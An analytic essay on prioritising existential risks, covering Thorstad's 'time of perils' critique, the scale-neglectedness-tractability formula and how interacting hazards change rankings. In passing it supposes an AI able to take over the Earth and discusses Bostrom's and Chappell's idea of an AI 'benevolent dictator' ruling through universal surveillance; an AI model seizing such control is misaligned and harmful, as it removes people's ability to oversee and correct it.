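Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. One faces it only for a weekend and has good reason to spend heavily on surviving. The other faces it for a year, will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

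He concludes that pessimism about the risk weakens the case for reducing it, but in this version of the model that is true only if the danger lasts long enough. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01 per cent, the one-tenth cut gains 160v if the present risk is 20 per cent a century and 20v if it is 2 per cent. With twenty dangerous centuries, it gains 3v at 20 per cent and 14v at 2 per cent. The gain from reaching safety is largest when r, the present risk per century, equals 1/N, where N is the number of dangerous centuries.

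### Reasons to expect safety

So the case for astronomical value needs a short period of danger, after which risk falls perhaps two-thousandfold, from 20 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Sagan blamed the danger on people becoming powerful without becoming wise. Ord compares humanity to a child and suggests it may grow up to be prudent, patient and united. Thorstad thinks these accounts lack detail. Voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are. A country with a twentieth of the world's people already has a twentieth of the world's lives to protect, so uniting everybody under one government would raise its stake in safety at most twentyfold. But risk need not fall in proportion to a government's stake in safety. A united world would have no arms races, and nobody knows how much of the risk comes from those.

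Settling other planets would protect humanity against an asteroid or a supervolcano, since two planets are very unlikely to suffer such a disaster at once. But Ord puts all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000 over the next hundred years, a tiny part of the total existential risk he estimates. Thorstad thinks an AI able to take over the Earth could probably also reach a few colonists on Mars, and people able to infect everyone on Earth could probably get the pathogen onto a spaceship. Settlements many light years away might give real protection, but he expects them to take many millennia. Richard Yetter Chappell, in *X-risk agnosticism*, thinks Thorstad is far too confident about what technology can do even a few centuries from now.

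Thorstad considers an economic argument among the best. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) modelled a society that divides its workers and researchers between making consumer goods, C, and making safety, H. The risk in each period is proportional to:

Cᵋ ÷ Hᵝ

The exponent ε sets how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β sets how strongly safety work lowers it. If both equal 1, doubling C and H together leaves the risk unchanged, so it falls only if safety grows faster than consumption. Aschenbrenner expects a society that plans well to make safety grow faster, because as people get richer, another dollar of consumption adds less to their lives, while they have more to lose by dying. The risk would first rise and then fall towards zero. He calls this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that some economists have proposed for pollution. He acknowledges that catastrophe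 may be unavoidable if growth raises the risk strongly and safety research quickly runs into diminishing returns.

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the data are consistent with the general idea that societies put more weight on safety as they grow richer. Thorstad replies that the risks people worry about most come from technology, not consumption. Research on safety can also create danger. For example, equipment for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it, and Ord himself thinks developing it would be a bad idea.

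The model also assumes that society makes the best choice for everyone, but safety is a global public good, so each country would rather leave the expense to others. A comment on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, which is about Aschenbrenner's work, quotes Carl Shulman making much the same criticism, that the model treats policy on existential risk as one decision by the whole world.

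Later work partly answers these objections. Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, treat technology as the source of danger and argue that faster progress usually lowers the total risk, because society spends less time at each dangerous stage. For example, if a stage carries a risk of 1 per cent a year, passing through it in ten years instead of twenty lowers the total from 18 to 10 per cent. They make exceptions for extreme failures of policy and for cases where the speed of progress is itself dangerous. Many people who fear advanced AI think it is such a case. In a December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero, because stopping growth would leave people living with the dangerous technology they already have.

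AI might also end the perils. Bostrom has suggested that a single entity with control over civilisation could manage all the other existential risks. Chappell gives the example of an AI "benevolent dictator" that finds threats through universal surveillance, though he would want strong liberal protections against abuse. *High risk, low reward* sets this argument aside as too large for one paper. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, also by Thorstad, argues that predictions of AI improving itself far beyond human ability rest on implausible assumptions about growth. If he is right, an AI guardian is less likely to arrive soon. It would also have to stay well-intentioned and in charge for thousands of centuries, which no experiment could test in advance.

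None of these arguments shows that safety is likely, but Chappell thinks they don't have to, because even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. Thorstad quotes him on this in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism. On the figures above, a 1 per cent chance that the perils last only five centuries is worth 0.82v, about eight times the 0.1v that the programme gains under constant danger. If the later risk were one in a million a century, the same chance would be worth 82v.

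Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit". He thinks any quantity is unlikely to fall permanently by a factor of several thousand, and that people should argue for such a drop at length before giving it even a 1 per cent probability. That is reasonable, but for the five-century case to matter less than the immediate gain of 0.1v, its probability would have to be below about one in 800, and it's hard to see what could justify that much confidence about the technology of the 2500s.

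### Three charges against the arithmetic

One of Thorstad's criticisms in *Three mistakes* is that other writers' published calculations confuse the risk in a single century with the cumulative risk over the whole future. Bostrom's cautious estimate, that cutting risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth 100 million lives, rests on humanity lasting ten million centuries. If the risk were the same in every century, humanity would have to keep it below about two in a million per century to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long. That is about 100,000 times lower than the 20 per cent many longtermists assume for this century.

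This criticism depends on the danger staying constant. If the risk is 20 per cent per century for five centuries and almost zero afterwards, humanity already has about a one in three chance of a long future. Cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ then raises that chance by 0.41 × 10⁻⁸. The gain is 41 million lives, so Bostrom's figure of 100 million would be too high by a factor of about two and a half.

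Thorstad next argues that people who estimate the benefit of reducing one hazard ignore the others. Somebody saved from a pandemic may still die in a nuclear war. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of life saved if spending $250 billion cut the risk from biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. They used three methods to estimate that risk, and assumed that without such a catastrophe, a population of ten billion would survive for a million years. Thorstad recalculated their results with a total risk of 20 per cent a century, and then again assuming that the money reduces only this century's risk.

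| Method for estimating biological risk | Original cost per year of life | With 20% total risk | With 20% total risk and a cut this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (0.5% to 2% a century) | $0.13 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| Model 2 (0.00016% to 0.008%) | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| Model 3 (0.005% to 0.014%) | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

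In the last column, every estimate is worse than Thorstad's $100 benchmark for global health. How much the change matters depends on the total risk. If that risk is 1 per cent a century instead of 20, the corrected figures for a permanent cut are close to the original ones for the second and third methods. The estimate of biological risk also matters a great deal, since the three methods differ by a factor of up to several thousand.

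*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post criticising Thorstad's argument, defends lower estimates of total risk. The economist Nicholas Stern used an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which means humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years. Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this risk is at least ten times too high, and a risk ten times lower gives about 10,000 years. Someone who finds the two figures equally credible should expect 5,500 years, which corresponds to an annual risk of 0.018 per cent, much closer to Ng's estimate than to Stern's. The post also points out that only extinction cuts the future off completely, so a nuclear war that left survivors would remove less of the benefit of having stopped a pandemic than the calculation assumes.

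The remaining criticism concerns population. William MacAskill has imagined Earth supporting ten billion people at a time for another 500 million years, or 50 quadrillion lives in total. Demographers expect the population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then shrink. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if women go on to have an average of 1.66 children each, only about 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Extinction would then prevent about two million times fewer lives than MacAskill's figure implies. Thorstad also cites work suggesting that wars and famines in the coming decades could prevent 1% to 10% as many future lives as extinction would. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to rank nuclear war higher.

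Settling space only partly restores the large estimates of what a lower risk today is worth. Christian Tarsney modelled a humanity that spreads in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. In his model, a programme to prevent extinction beats a global health programme of the same cost only if the later extinction risk is below about 1.3 per cent a century. If each colony takes a thousand years to fill up before it sends out settlers, as Thorstad supposes, the limit drops to about 0.15 per cent.

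Chappell answers that standard population models cannot be used to predict what will happen after artificial wombs are invented. Thorstad doubts that such technology would raise birth rates, because they fell even as washing machines, disposable nappies and fertility treatment made it easier to have children. But he accepts that digital minds might expand much further than humans if their makers programmed them to want to. Both sides are projecting over centuries for which there is no data, so a birth rate fixed at 1.66 forever and a planet that is always full are both assumptions.

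### What this changes in a ranking of hazards

These disputes matter much less for choosing between hazards than for choosing between causes, because the value of the future cancels out of a comparison between two extinction hazards. This is true even if danger continues. Under constant danger, a programme that removes an amount *a* of this century's risk gains *a* × v/r, and the multiplier v/r is the same for every hazard.

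The multiplier does not cancel if dealing with one hazard also changes how long the danger lasts. AI is the clearest case, because a well-controlled AI might help to remove the other risks. If the risk is 20 per cent per century for ten centuries and 0.01 per cent per century afterwards, the future is worth about 1,077v. If the period of high risk lasts five centuries instead, the future is worth about 3,279v, or about 2,200v more. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, adds 27v in the ten-century case. A programme with a 1.2 per cent chance of halving the period of high risk would therefore be worth about as much as one certain to cut this century's risk by a tenth.

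Two programmes, one on pandemics and one on AI, might therefore reduce today's risk by the same number of percentage points and still differ in value. If the AI programme also had a 1 per cent chance of shortening the dangerous period from ten centuries to five, it would be worth nearly twice as much. That 1 per cent would be a guess, and most of the case for putting AI first could depend on it. The same applies to any programme with lasting effects, such as a disease-detection network that later generations keep running.

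The effect can also count against a programme. A long ban on advanced AI, for example, might cut this century's risk by a tenth but make the perils last eleven centuries instead of ten. If the added century were as dangerous as the rest, the value of the future would fall from 1,077v to about 884v, and the ban would do more harm than good. But if AI is the source of most of the danger, a century without advanced AI would be much safer than the rest.

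## Scale, neglectedness and tractability as a formula

An extra dollar can do much more good against one hazard than another, even when both threaten the same future, because one may already have thousands of people working on it or may be much harder to reduce. Many funders in effective altruism therefore judge problems on three criteria. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem, and neglectedness is how few resources already go to it. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve.

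### From a checklist to three ratios

According to the EA Forum's entry *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the criteria around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The project later became the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky was choosing among areas of American policy, such as criminal justice and drug policy, not threats to human survival.

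Karnofsky (2014), in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, listed importance, tractability and "crowdedness", and claimed little precision for any of them. He thought he could sort areas into enormously important, reasonably important and relatively unimportant, but not much more finely than that. He singled out causes for tractability only if they had an unusual window of opportunity or were stuck in a stalemate. Crowdedness was hard to sum up in one number because an area might have plenty of academic research but hardly any think-tank work.

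He looked for causes that stood out on one criterion and did at least as well as similar causes on the other two, without multiplying the three together. He also warned that the criteria overlap, because gaps in the existing work are a reason to expect progress.

The foundation still uses the checklist loosely. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) explains that staff now put much more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, which they found hard to judge a few years ahead. They will also fund work in a crowded field if the problem is big enough.

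Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute worked out a numerical version in late 2014, and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours published it in 2016. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* starts from the good done by an extra dollar or an extra worker. That is hard to estimate in one go, so the formula splits it into three ratios:

Scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved  
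Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources  
Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When we multiply the ratios, "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources" cancel, leaving good done ÷ extra dollar.

Suppose that solving a problem would save 100,000 lives, so that each percentage point is worth 1,000 lives. The problem receives $10 million a year, which means that an extra dollar is an increase of 0.00001 per cent. If a 1 per cent increase in resources solves 0.05 per cent of the problem, then:

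1,000 × 0.05 × 0.00001 = 0.0005 lives per dollar, or one life for $2,000

### Why neglectedness counts

Neglectedness matters because people usually take the best opportunities first, so later money tends to achieve less. 80,000 Hours thinks returns are most likely logarithmic, so each doubling of resources would solve the same share of the problem.

Call that share *s*. Raising a budget from $10 million to $20 million solves *s* for $10 million, while raising it from $1 billion to $2 billion solves the same *s* for a hundred times as much. To find out what the next dollar achieves, write R for the present resources, R₀ for some earlier level, and ln for the natural logarithm:

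Share solved since R₀ = s × ln(R/R₀) ÷ ln 2

Every doubling of R adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the logarithm, and so adds *s* to the share solved. Differentiating with respect to R gives the share that one more dollar solves:

Marginal share solved = s ÷ (R ln 2)

The progress from each extra dollar falls as R grows, so it is a tenth as large for a problem with ten times the resources. If solving the whole problem is worth G, the next dollar is worth G × s ÷ (R ln 2).

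The curve can't be right at either end. It has no upper limit, so enough doublings would solve more than the whole problem, and it implies that the first dollar spent on an untouched problem is infinitely productive.

Cotton-Barratt arrived at the same shape from a different starting point. His article *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* describes problems that people solve all at once, when total effort passes a threshold, and nobody knows where the threshold is. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, then worked out what an extra dollar is worth. Let z be the total spent so far, and q the chance of success by the time the total reaches some larger amount y. If each doubling on the way is equally likely to bring success, then:

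Value of the next dollar = G × k ÷ z, where k = q ÷ ln(y/z)

G is the scale, 1/z is the neglectedness, and k measures tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the three criteria, and he took the match as some evidence that they are robust.

His formula also suggests that tractability varies less than scale and neglectedness do. For a problem with an even chance of being solved by the time total effort has grown tenfold, k is 0.22, while for one that reaches an even chance only after effort has grown a millionfold, k is 0.036. The second problem may need 100,000 times as much work, but it is still about a sixth as tractable. Cotton-Barratt makes exceptions for problems that are probably impossible, such as building a perpetual motion machine, and for those that nobody could solve soon, such as sending people to other stars.

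He applied a version of the formula to nuclear fusion, using rough figures of $5 billion in annual spending, $1,000 billion in annual benefits, and a 50% chance of success after a hundredfold increase in effort. The result was $22 of benefit per dollar, which he thought was high enough to justify a more careful calculation.

### A worked comparison, and how it can flip

Suppose problem A is ten times larger than problem B but receives a hundred times as much money. The figures here are invented.

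| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by solving all of it | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Present spending per year | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Share solved by each doubling | 10% | 10% |
| Cost of saving one more life | about $6,900 | about $690 |

The next dollar does ten times more good on B. The same reasoning applies to cancer and tuberculosis, which Coefficient Giving compares. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but gets about a hundred times as much research money. If doubling either research budget would solve the same share of the disease, another dollar would do about twelve times more good on tuberculosis.

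This comparison ranks uses of the next dollar, not of a whole budget. B's lead shrinks as its funding grows, and disappears once B receives $100 million a year. A government with an extra $500 million a year should start with B, but on these figures should end up giving about $127 million to B and $373 million to A. For this reason, 80,000 Hours advises large groups to look for the best way to divide people among problems rather than send everyone to the top-ranked one.

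Now suppose that work on B achieves nothing until annual spending reaches $60 million, perhaps because it needs an expensive laboratory. A donor with $1 million would save no lives by giving to B but about 144 by giving to A, so A now ranks higher. A donor with $50 million could cover B's whole shortfall. If work on B then achieves as much as it would have on the smooth curve, that donor would save about 26,000 lives by giving to B and about 7,000 by giving to A, so B ranks higher again. A small donor might also do well by giving to B if others are ready to supply the rest.

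Saulius Šimčikas (2020) describes running into this problem in *A cause can be too neglected*. He found several animal welfare issues that almost nobody worked on, such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, and at first he counted this neglect as an advantage. He came to think it was also a disadvantage, because anyone starting on a new cause has set-up costs and has to gather the basic knowledge alone.

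### Scoring in points

Budgets and benefits differ by factors of thousands or millions, so 80,000 Hours scores each criterion on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean a tenfold increase. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so an analyst can add the points for the three criteria and compare totals.

| Points | Scale: cut in extinction risk | Neglectedness: present spending per year | Tractability: share solved by doubling the effort |
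|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001% | $100 billion | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.00001% | $1 billion | 1% |
| 8 | 0.001% | $10 million | 100% |
| 12 | 0.1% | $100,000 or less | – |
| 16 | 10% | – | – |

In the example above, A scores two more points than B for scale and four fewer for neglectedness. B's total is therefore two points higher, which corresponds to the same tenfold difference.

80,000 Hours also converts total scores back into effects, so a total of 28 means that one extra worker reduces existential risk by 0.001 percentage points. For example, a problem might carry a 10 per cent risk (16 points) and have 100 people working on it (8 points), and doubling that number might solve 1 per cent of it (4 points). Another 100 people would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, or 0.001 percentage points each. 80,000 Hours advises readers not to rely on these absolute figures, and treats a gap of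 three points or fewer between two problems' scores as a close call. Some gaps imply that one problem is 10,000 times better to work on than another, which its staff don't believe.

The scale column includes measures other than extinction risk. Cutting that risk by one percentage point gets 14 points, the same as saving a billion years of healthy life every year or adding $100 trillion to world output. People with different moral views will reject these equivalences, but someone comparing two extinction hazards doesn't need them, because both hazards are scored on extinction risk.

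The scores also depend on where the analyst draws the boundaries of a problem. Malaria scores better than global health as a whole because it is an unusually promising part of it, and 80,000 Hours admits that a motivated person could raise or lower a score by redrawing the boundary. Scale and spending must also cover the same problem. Someone who counts only the deaths from engineered pandemics but all the money spent on infectious disease will make engineered pandemics look much less neglected than they are.

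People with other aims also do a lot of useful work on a problem. Much biomedical research helps against ageing, for example, though few of the researchers would say they study ageing. 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort when scoring neglectedness, and lowers the tractability score where researchers with other aims have probably already tried the promising ideas.

### True by definition

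*Against neglectedness*, a 2017 post by the pseudonymous Arepo, objects that the formula's intermediate terms cancel, whatever they measure. One could just as well multiply good done per dragon in Westeros by dragons in Westeros per dollar and still get good done per dollar. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) argues more mildly that the identity holds for any relation between effort and progress, so by itself it gives no information about the prospects for future work.

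That is correct, but a definition can still be useful if its parts are easier to estimate than the whole. A shop's revenue equals the number of customers times the average sale, and the shopkeeper can count customers. Researchers may likewise find it easier to judge what doubling AI safety work would achieve, and to count the people doing it, than to guess what another $1,000 would do. An analyst can use the formula to make predictions only by also assuming that *s* stays roughly constant as budgets grow. That assumption can be false, so anyone who relies on the scores should defend it.

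Arepo also points out that the formula can't be applied to a problem nobody has worked on, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. This seldom matters in practice, because most people are considering a small addition to existing work, and 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million already goes to any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

A more serious complaint is that neglectedness is redundant if a funder can already estimate what another million dollars would achieve, because the funder then doesn't need to know the existing budget. Shulman and Thornley, for instance, compared the cost of their package of measures directly with the fall in risk they expected from it. A funder who can't make such an estimate may not be able to calculate the tractability ratio either, since that also requires knowing how much extra money would achieve.

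In *Evaluation frameworks* (2016), Michael Dickens accepts the three criteria as a stand-in for marginal impact when they are easier to measure, but notes that people generally choose between interventions rather than whole causes. A crowded field can contain an excellent project that nobody has funded.

80,000 Hours agrees that direct estimates are sensible where good data exist. It defends using the three criteria for political advocacy, original research and fields without well-studied interventions, which cover a large part of the work on existential risk. That seems reasonable, provided evidence about an actual programme takes precedence over the points once somebody has it. A cautious way to use the criteria is to rank risks by comparing scale with present spending, then ask whether political opposition or weak incentives are bad enough to reverse the ranking.

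### When returns rise

The case for neglected problems depends on diminishing returns, and critics have given several reasons to doubt that returns diminish. Arepo argues that early workers may have to do years of groundwork before anyone can identify the best opportunities. People also don't always take the best opportunities first. Arepo found that four of the 76 British animal charities on a Wikipedia list appeared to focus on factory farming, which many in effective altruism consider the most important near-term problem in animal welfare. Larger problems should also have more easy tasks, so their returns should fall more slowly.

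In politics, success may attract more effort. *Neglectedness is overrated* (2025) gives the example of a demonstration that grows more powerful with each protester. Donny Feng thinks most returns follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again, and gives solar energy as an example. Investment in renewables, most of it in solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar supplies only about 7 per cent of the world's electricity, so it may still be in its fast phase. This is weak evidence about donations, though, because most of the investment comes from companies that expect a profit, and a donor's extra dollar could add very little.

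The more neglected problem isn't always the better one to fund, even if returns diminish everywhere, as *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* (2018) argues. In the example of A and B, suppose that each doubling of funding solves 10 per cent of A but only 0.5 per cent of B. The next dollar then does twice as much good on A, although B has a hundredth of A's funding.

80,000 Hours replies that diminishing returns are the norm across whole problems, and that increasing returns are more likely within a single organisation or at very small scales. It adds that neglect is a good sign only when others have neglected the problem for bad reasons. It believes existential risk meets this condition, because society places too little value on future generations. The argument depends on this moral claim, and it favours one existential hazard over another only if people undervalue work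 on that hazard more.

Another objection concerns problems that yield no benefit until they are solved. Arepo suggests that AI alignment may be one, if an almost aligned system is as dangerous as an unaligned one. Every hour of work towards the solution would then be equally necessary, and it wouldn't matter who did the easy parts.

Cotton-Barratt offers an answer with a model that assumes this kind of all-or-nothing problem. Because nobody knows how much work is needed, each extra dollar has some chance of completing the solution, and that chance falls as total spending grows. But this depends on the amount of work needed being uncertain over a wide range. If engineers knew that a solution would take exactly $1 billion of work, the amount already spent would be no reason to avoid funding it, and the next dollar might even do the most good on a nearly finished project.

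### Uncertain factors that move together

Analysts usually estimate each factor separately and then multiply the averages. That gives the right expected value only if the factors are uncorrelated. St Jules (2020), in *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?*, suggests they may be correlated for AI, because how powerful AI becomes probably affects both how much is at stake and how hard the problem is.

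Suppose two cases are equally likely. In the first, solving the problem is worth 100 units and doubling the effort solves 1 per cent of it. In the second, solving the problem is worth 10 units and doubling the effort solves 10 per cent of it.

Multiplying the averages: 55 × 5.5% = 3.0 units  
Correct expected value: ½ × (100 × 1%) + ½ × (10 × 10%) = 1 unit

The shortcut makes the problem look three times better than it is. If the stakes were high in the easy case instead, the correct answer would be about 5 units and the shortcut's answer would be too low. St Jules shows that this error, which tends to grow with the uncertainty, has no fixed limit.

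Averaging logarithmic points instead of the quantities they represent introduces another error. If a benefit has a 10 per cent chance of being worth 1 billion and a 90 per cent chance of being worth 1 million, its expected value is about 101 million, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to only about 2 million. St Jules puts this gap at roughly two points on the 80,000 Hours scale, but it is 3.4, because the two figures differ fiftyfold and two points represent a factor of ten. The error is large enough to make a clear lead look like a close call, and it understates unlikely but enormous benefits, which are common in existential risk.

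Points also can't represent work that does more harm than good, because a negative number has no logarithm. An analyst who thinks only in points may forget to ask whether a research programme could make a hazard worse.

St Jules would keep the criteria, which he thinks are mostly sound in theory, and he thinks the larger organisations mostly avoid the mistakes with logarithms. When a commenter asked for a decision that had gone wrong, he could point only to one doubtful score. 80,000 Hours gave health in poor countries two points for neglectedness, although with spending of $300 billion a year it should perhaps have scored below zero. He suggests writing down a range of values for each factor, checking how far correlations could shift the result, and modelling the correlations if they could change the ranking. Another commenter worried that so much mathematics would make a rough guide look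 precise. St Jules and this commenter are both right, because the correction is easy to state but needs an estimate of the correlation, for which there is rarely any evidence.

### Leverage, and effects that last

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) shows how the usual definitions mislead when returns are constant. Suppose every $1 million solves 0.1 per cent of a problem, however much people have already spent. Doubling a $10 million budget solves 1 per cent, and doubling a $100 million budget solves 10 per cent. Tractability appears to rise tenfold with the budget, though the work is no easier. Neglectedness falls by the same factor, so the product of the two is still correct, but neither number means much alone.

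They suggest replacing neglectedness with leverage, which compares the next unit of work with the average unit over the whole job:

Progress from the next unit = (whole problem ÷ total work needed) × leverage

If a complete solution costs $1 billion, the average $1 million solves 0.1 per cent of the problem. If the next $1 million would solve 0.5 per cent, leverage, the ratio of the second figure to the first, is 5. Leverage stays the same at any level of spending if returns are constant, and falls as the work proceeds if returns diminish. A well-funded problem can still have high leverage if easy tasks remain.

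This deals with the objection about rising returns, but it requires estimating the total work needed, and nobody knows that total for AI alignment. Leverage also describes only the present moment. In the example with the $60 million minimum, B has no leverage for a small donor, and that figure doesn't show how good B would become for a donor who could pay the full amount.

The significance, persistence and contingency framework addresses a different gap, which is how to estimate the scale of something with long-lasting effects. Significance is the value a state of affairs adds per year, persistence is how long it lasts, and contingency is the share of that duration that depends on the action. Suppose a treaty saves 1,000 lives a year for 50 years, but other governments would have signed the same treaty ten years later and kept it until the same date. Its contingency is 10/50, or 0.2:

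1,000 lives a year × 50 years × 0.2 = 10,000 lives

An analyst who left out contingency would credit the treaty with 50,000.

When outcomes are uncertain, MacAskill and colleagues use expected durations. This separates persistence from contingency, which tend to be conflated in the dispute between Thorstad and his critics. In Thorstad's model, a programme that cuts this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent adds a tenth of a century to humanity's expected future if the risk in later centuries stays at 20 per cent forever, but about 82 centuries if it falls to 0.01 per cent after five centuries. Contingency, the gain as a share of the expected future with the programme, is about 2.4 per cent in both cases (0.1 of 4.1 centuries and 82 of about 3,361). The whole difference in value comes from persistence, which depends on what happens in later centuries.

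## When risks combine, share causes or arrive at different times

Scoring each hazard separately, by multiplying its scale, neglectedness and tractability, ignores how work on one hazard can affect the value of work on another. Humanity has to survive all of its hazards, some of which share causes, and some may arrive much sooner than others. A ranking built from separate scores can therefore be wrong.

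### Why a bigger risk counts for more than its size

Suppose two independent hazards threaten humanity this century, one with a risk of 90 per cent and the other 10 per cent. Humanity has a 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 per cent, chance of surviving both, so the total risk is 91 per cent.

Remove the 90% hazard: total falls from 91% to 10%, a gain of 81 points  
Remove the 10% hazard: total falls from 91% to 90%, a gain of 1 point

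The larger risk is 81 times as important, not nine times. Removing the smaller hazard helps only if humanity survives the larger one, which happens in one case out of ten. For two independent risks, r₁ and r₂:

Relative importance = r₁(1 − r₂) ÷ r₂(1 − r₁)

The correction is small for Ord's estimates of about 10 per cent for AI and one in 30, or 3.3 per cent, for engineered pandemics. If these risks are independent, their combined probability is 12.97 per cent. Removing the AI risk would cut that total by 9.67 percentage points and removing the pandemic risk would cut it by 2.97, so AI is 3.26 times as important. Dividing the AI risk by the pandemic risk gives 3.03.

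Adam Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked participants to divide a fixed budget among several independent existential risks, and on average they spread the money too evenly. In one of the researchers' examples, humanity has a 4 per cent chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40 per cent chance of surviving another. Raising the first chance to 9 per cent gives a 3.6 per cent chance of surviving both, while doubling the second to 80 per cent gives only 3.2 per cent. The researchers suggest showing decision-makers whole budgets, each labelled with its effect on total risk, instead of one programme at a time.

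A commenter objected that the real risks are far lower than those in the experiment. Elga agreed that the effect is modest when humanity has a better than 90 per cent chance of surviving each hazard. If the chances are 90 and 99 per cent, a small improvement in the chance of surviving the more dangerous hazard is worth only 10 per cent more than the same improvement for the other.

The assumption of independence matters more. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of notes on Ord's book, quotes his view that most pairs of risks are probably positively correlated. A world that governs AI badly may well govern biotechnology badly too. The notes also describe a check that Ord recommends, which is to redo the sums with the risks fully correlated and then fully anti-correlated. For risks of 10 and 3.3 per cent, the results are:

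| How the two hazards are related | Total risk | Gain from removing the 10% hazard | Gain from removing the 3.3% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| They would never both strike | 13.3% | 10 points | 3.3 points |
| Independent | 12.97% | 9.67 points | 2.97 points |
| The smaller would strike only where the larger would too | 10% | 6.7 points | 0 |

In the bottom row, reducing only the smaller hazard achieves nothing, because the larger one would end humanity anyway. But removing a cause that the two hazards share could gain the full 10 points.

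If hazards are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, Ord would give each one a share of the world's spending equal to its share of the total risk. The same rule follows if returns are logarithmic, because the benefit of the next dollar is then proportional to the size of the risk divided by current spending. On Ord's figures, a $100 million budget for AI and engineered pandemics would give about $75 million to AI and $25 million to pandemics.

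### When every project passes the test but the whole set fails

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, found another kind of interaction, in which several projects to avert catastrophes can each pass a cost-benefit test alone, although society would do better to carry out only some of them. They modelled catastrophes that reduce what people can consume, not extinction.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to strike at a future date, and each would halve consumption. Averting either one costs 35 per cent of consumption, both now and at that date. Facing both, society would give up as much as 40 per cent to avert one, so each project looks worthwhile. But once society has dealt with one catastrophe, it expects to be better off, and the loss from the other matters less. It would then give up only 33 per cent to avert the second, which is less than the cost,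 so it should avert exactly one.

For longer lists, Martin and Pindyck convert benefits and costs into units of wellbeing. They define w as the largest share of consumption that society would give up for ever to avert a catastrophe, and τ as the share that averting it costs. A third number, η, measures how much more an extra dollar matters to people as they get poorer, and they usually take it to be above 1.

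Benefit: B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1  
Cost: K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1

Society should then avert the set of catastrophes with the highest score:

Score = (1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of the (1 + K)s)

The benefits of averting several catastrophes add, while the costs multiply. In one example, averting a large catastrophe has benefit B = 1 and cost K = 0.5, and averting either of two smaller ones has B = 0.6 and K = 0.25.

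| Catastrophes averted | 1 + sum of benefits | Product of costs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One small | 1.6 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| The large one | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| The large one and one small | 2.6 | 1.88 | 1.39 |
| All three | 3.2 | 2.34 | 1.37 |
| Both small | 2.2 | 1.56 | 1.41 |

A government that could avert only one catastrophe should choose the large one. If it can avert more, it should avert both small ones and leave the large one alone. Starting with the best single project and then adding the next best would never lead to this set. The analyst can safely discard any project that costs more than its benefit when considered alone, but may have to compare every combination of the rest, and seven catastrophes can be combined in 128 ways.

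Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to seven catastrophes: a mega-virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. With η at 2, society should avert all of them except climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With η at 4, it should avert climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The answer changes because climate catastrophe is rare but very severe, and severity matters more at a higher η, when people dread deep poverty more. Martin and Pindyck stress that the inputs are rough, and some are other authors' subjective guesses.

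We shouldn't apply this result directly to extinction, because there would be no survivors to feel poorer. In the simple arithmetic of independent risks, the interaction is the opposite, and dealing with one risk makes it more worthwhile to deal with the other. Removing both the 10 per cent and the 3.3 per cent hazard gains 12.97 percentage points, slightly more than the 12.64 from adding their separate gains.

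*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds that the more likely extinction is, the more heavily people discount the future, and the less reason they have to make long-term investments, including in preventing extinction. A nuclear war could kill everybody or leave billions of poor survivors, so both kinds of interaction apply to it. Their combined effect depends on how likely each outcome is.

### Causes that several hazards share

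If one policy would prevent both nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism, Martin and Pindyck treat the two as a single catastrophe that strikes at their combined rate. A list of risks grouped by the policies that would prevent them may therefore look quite different from a list of individual hazards.

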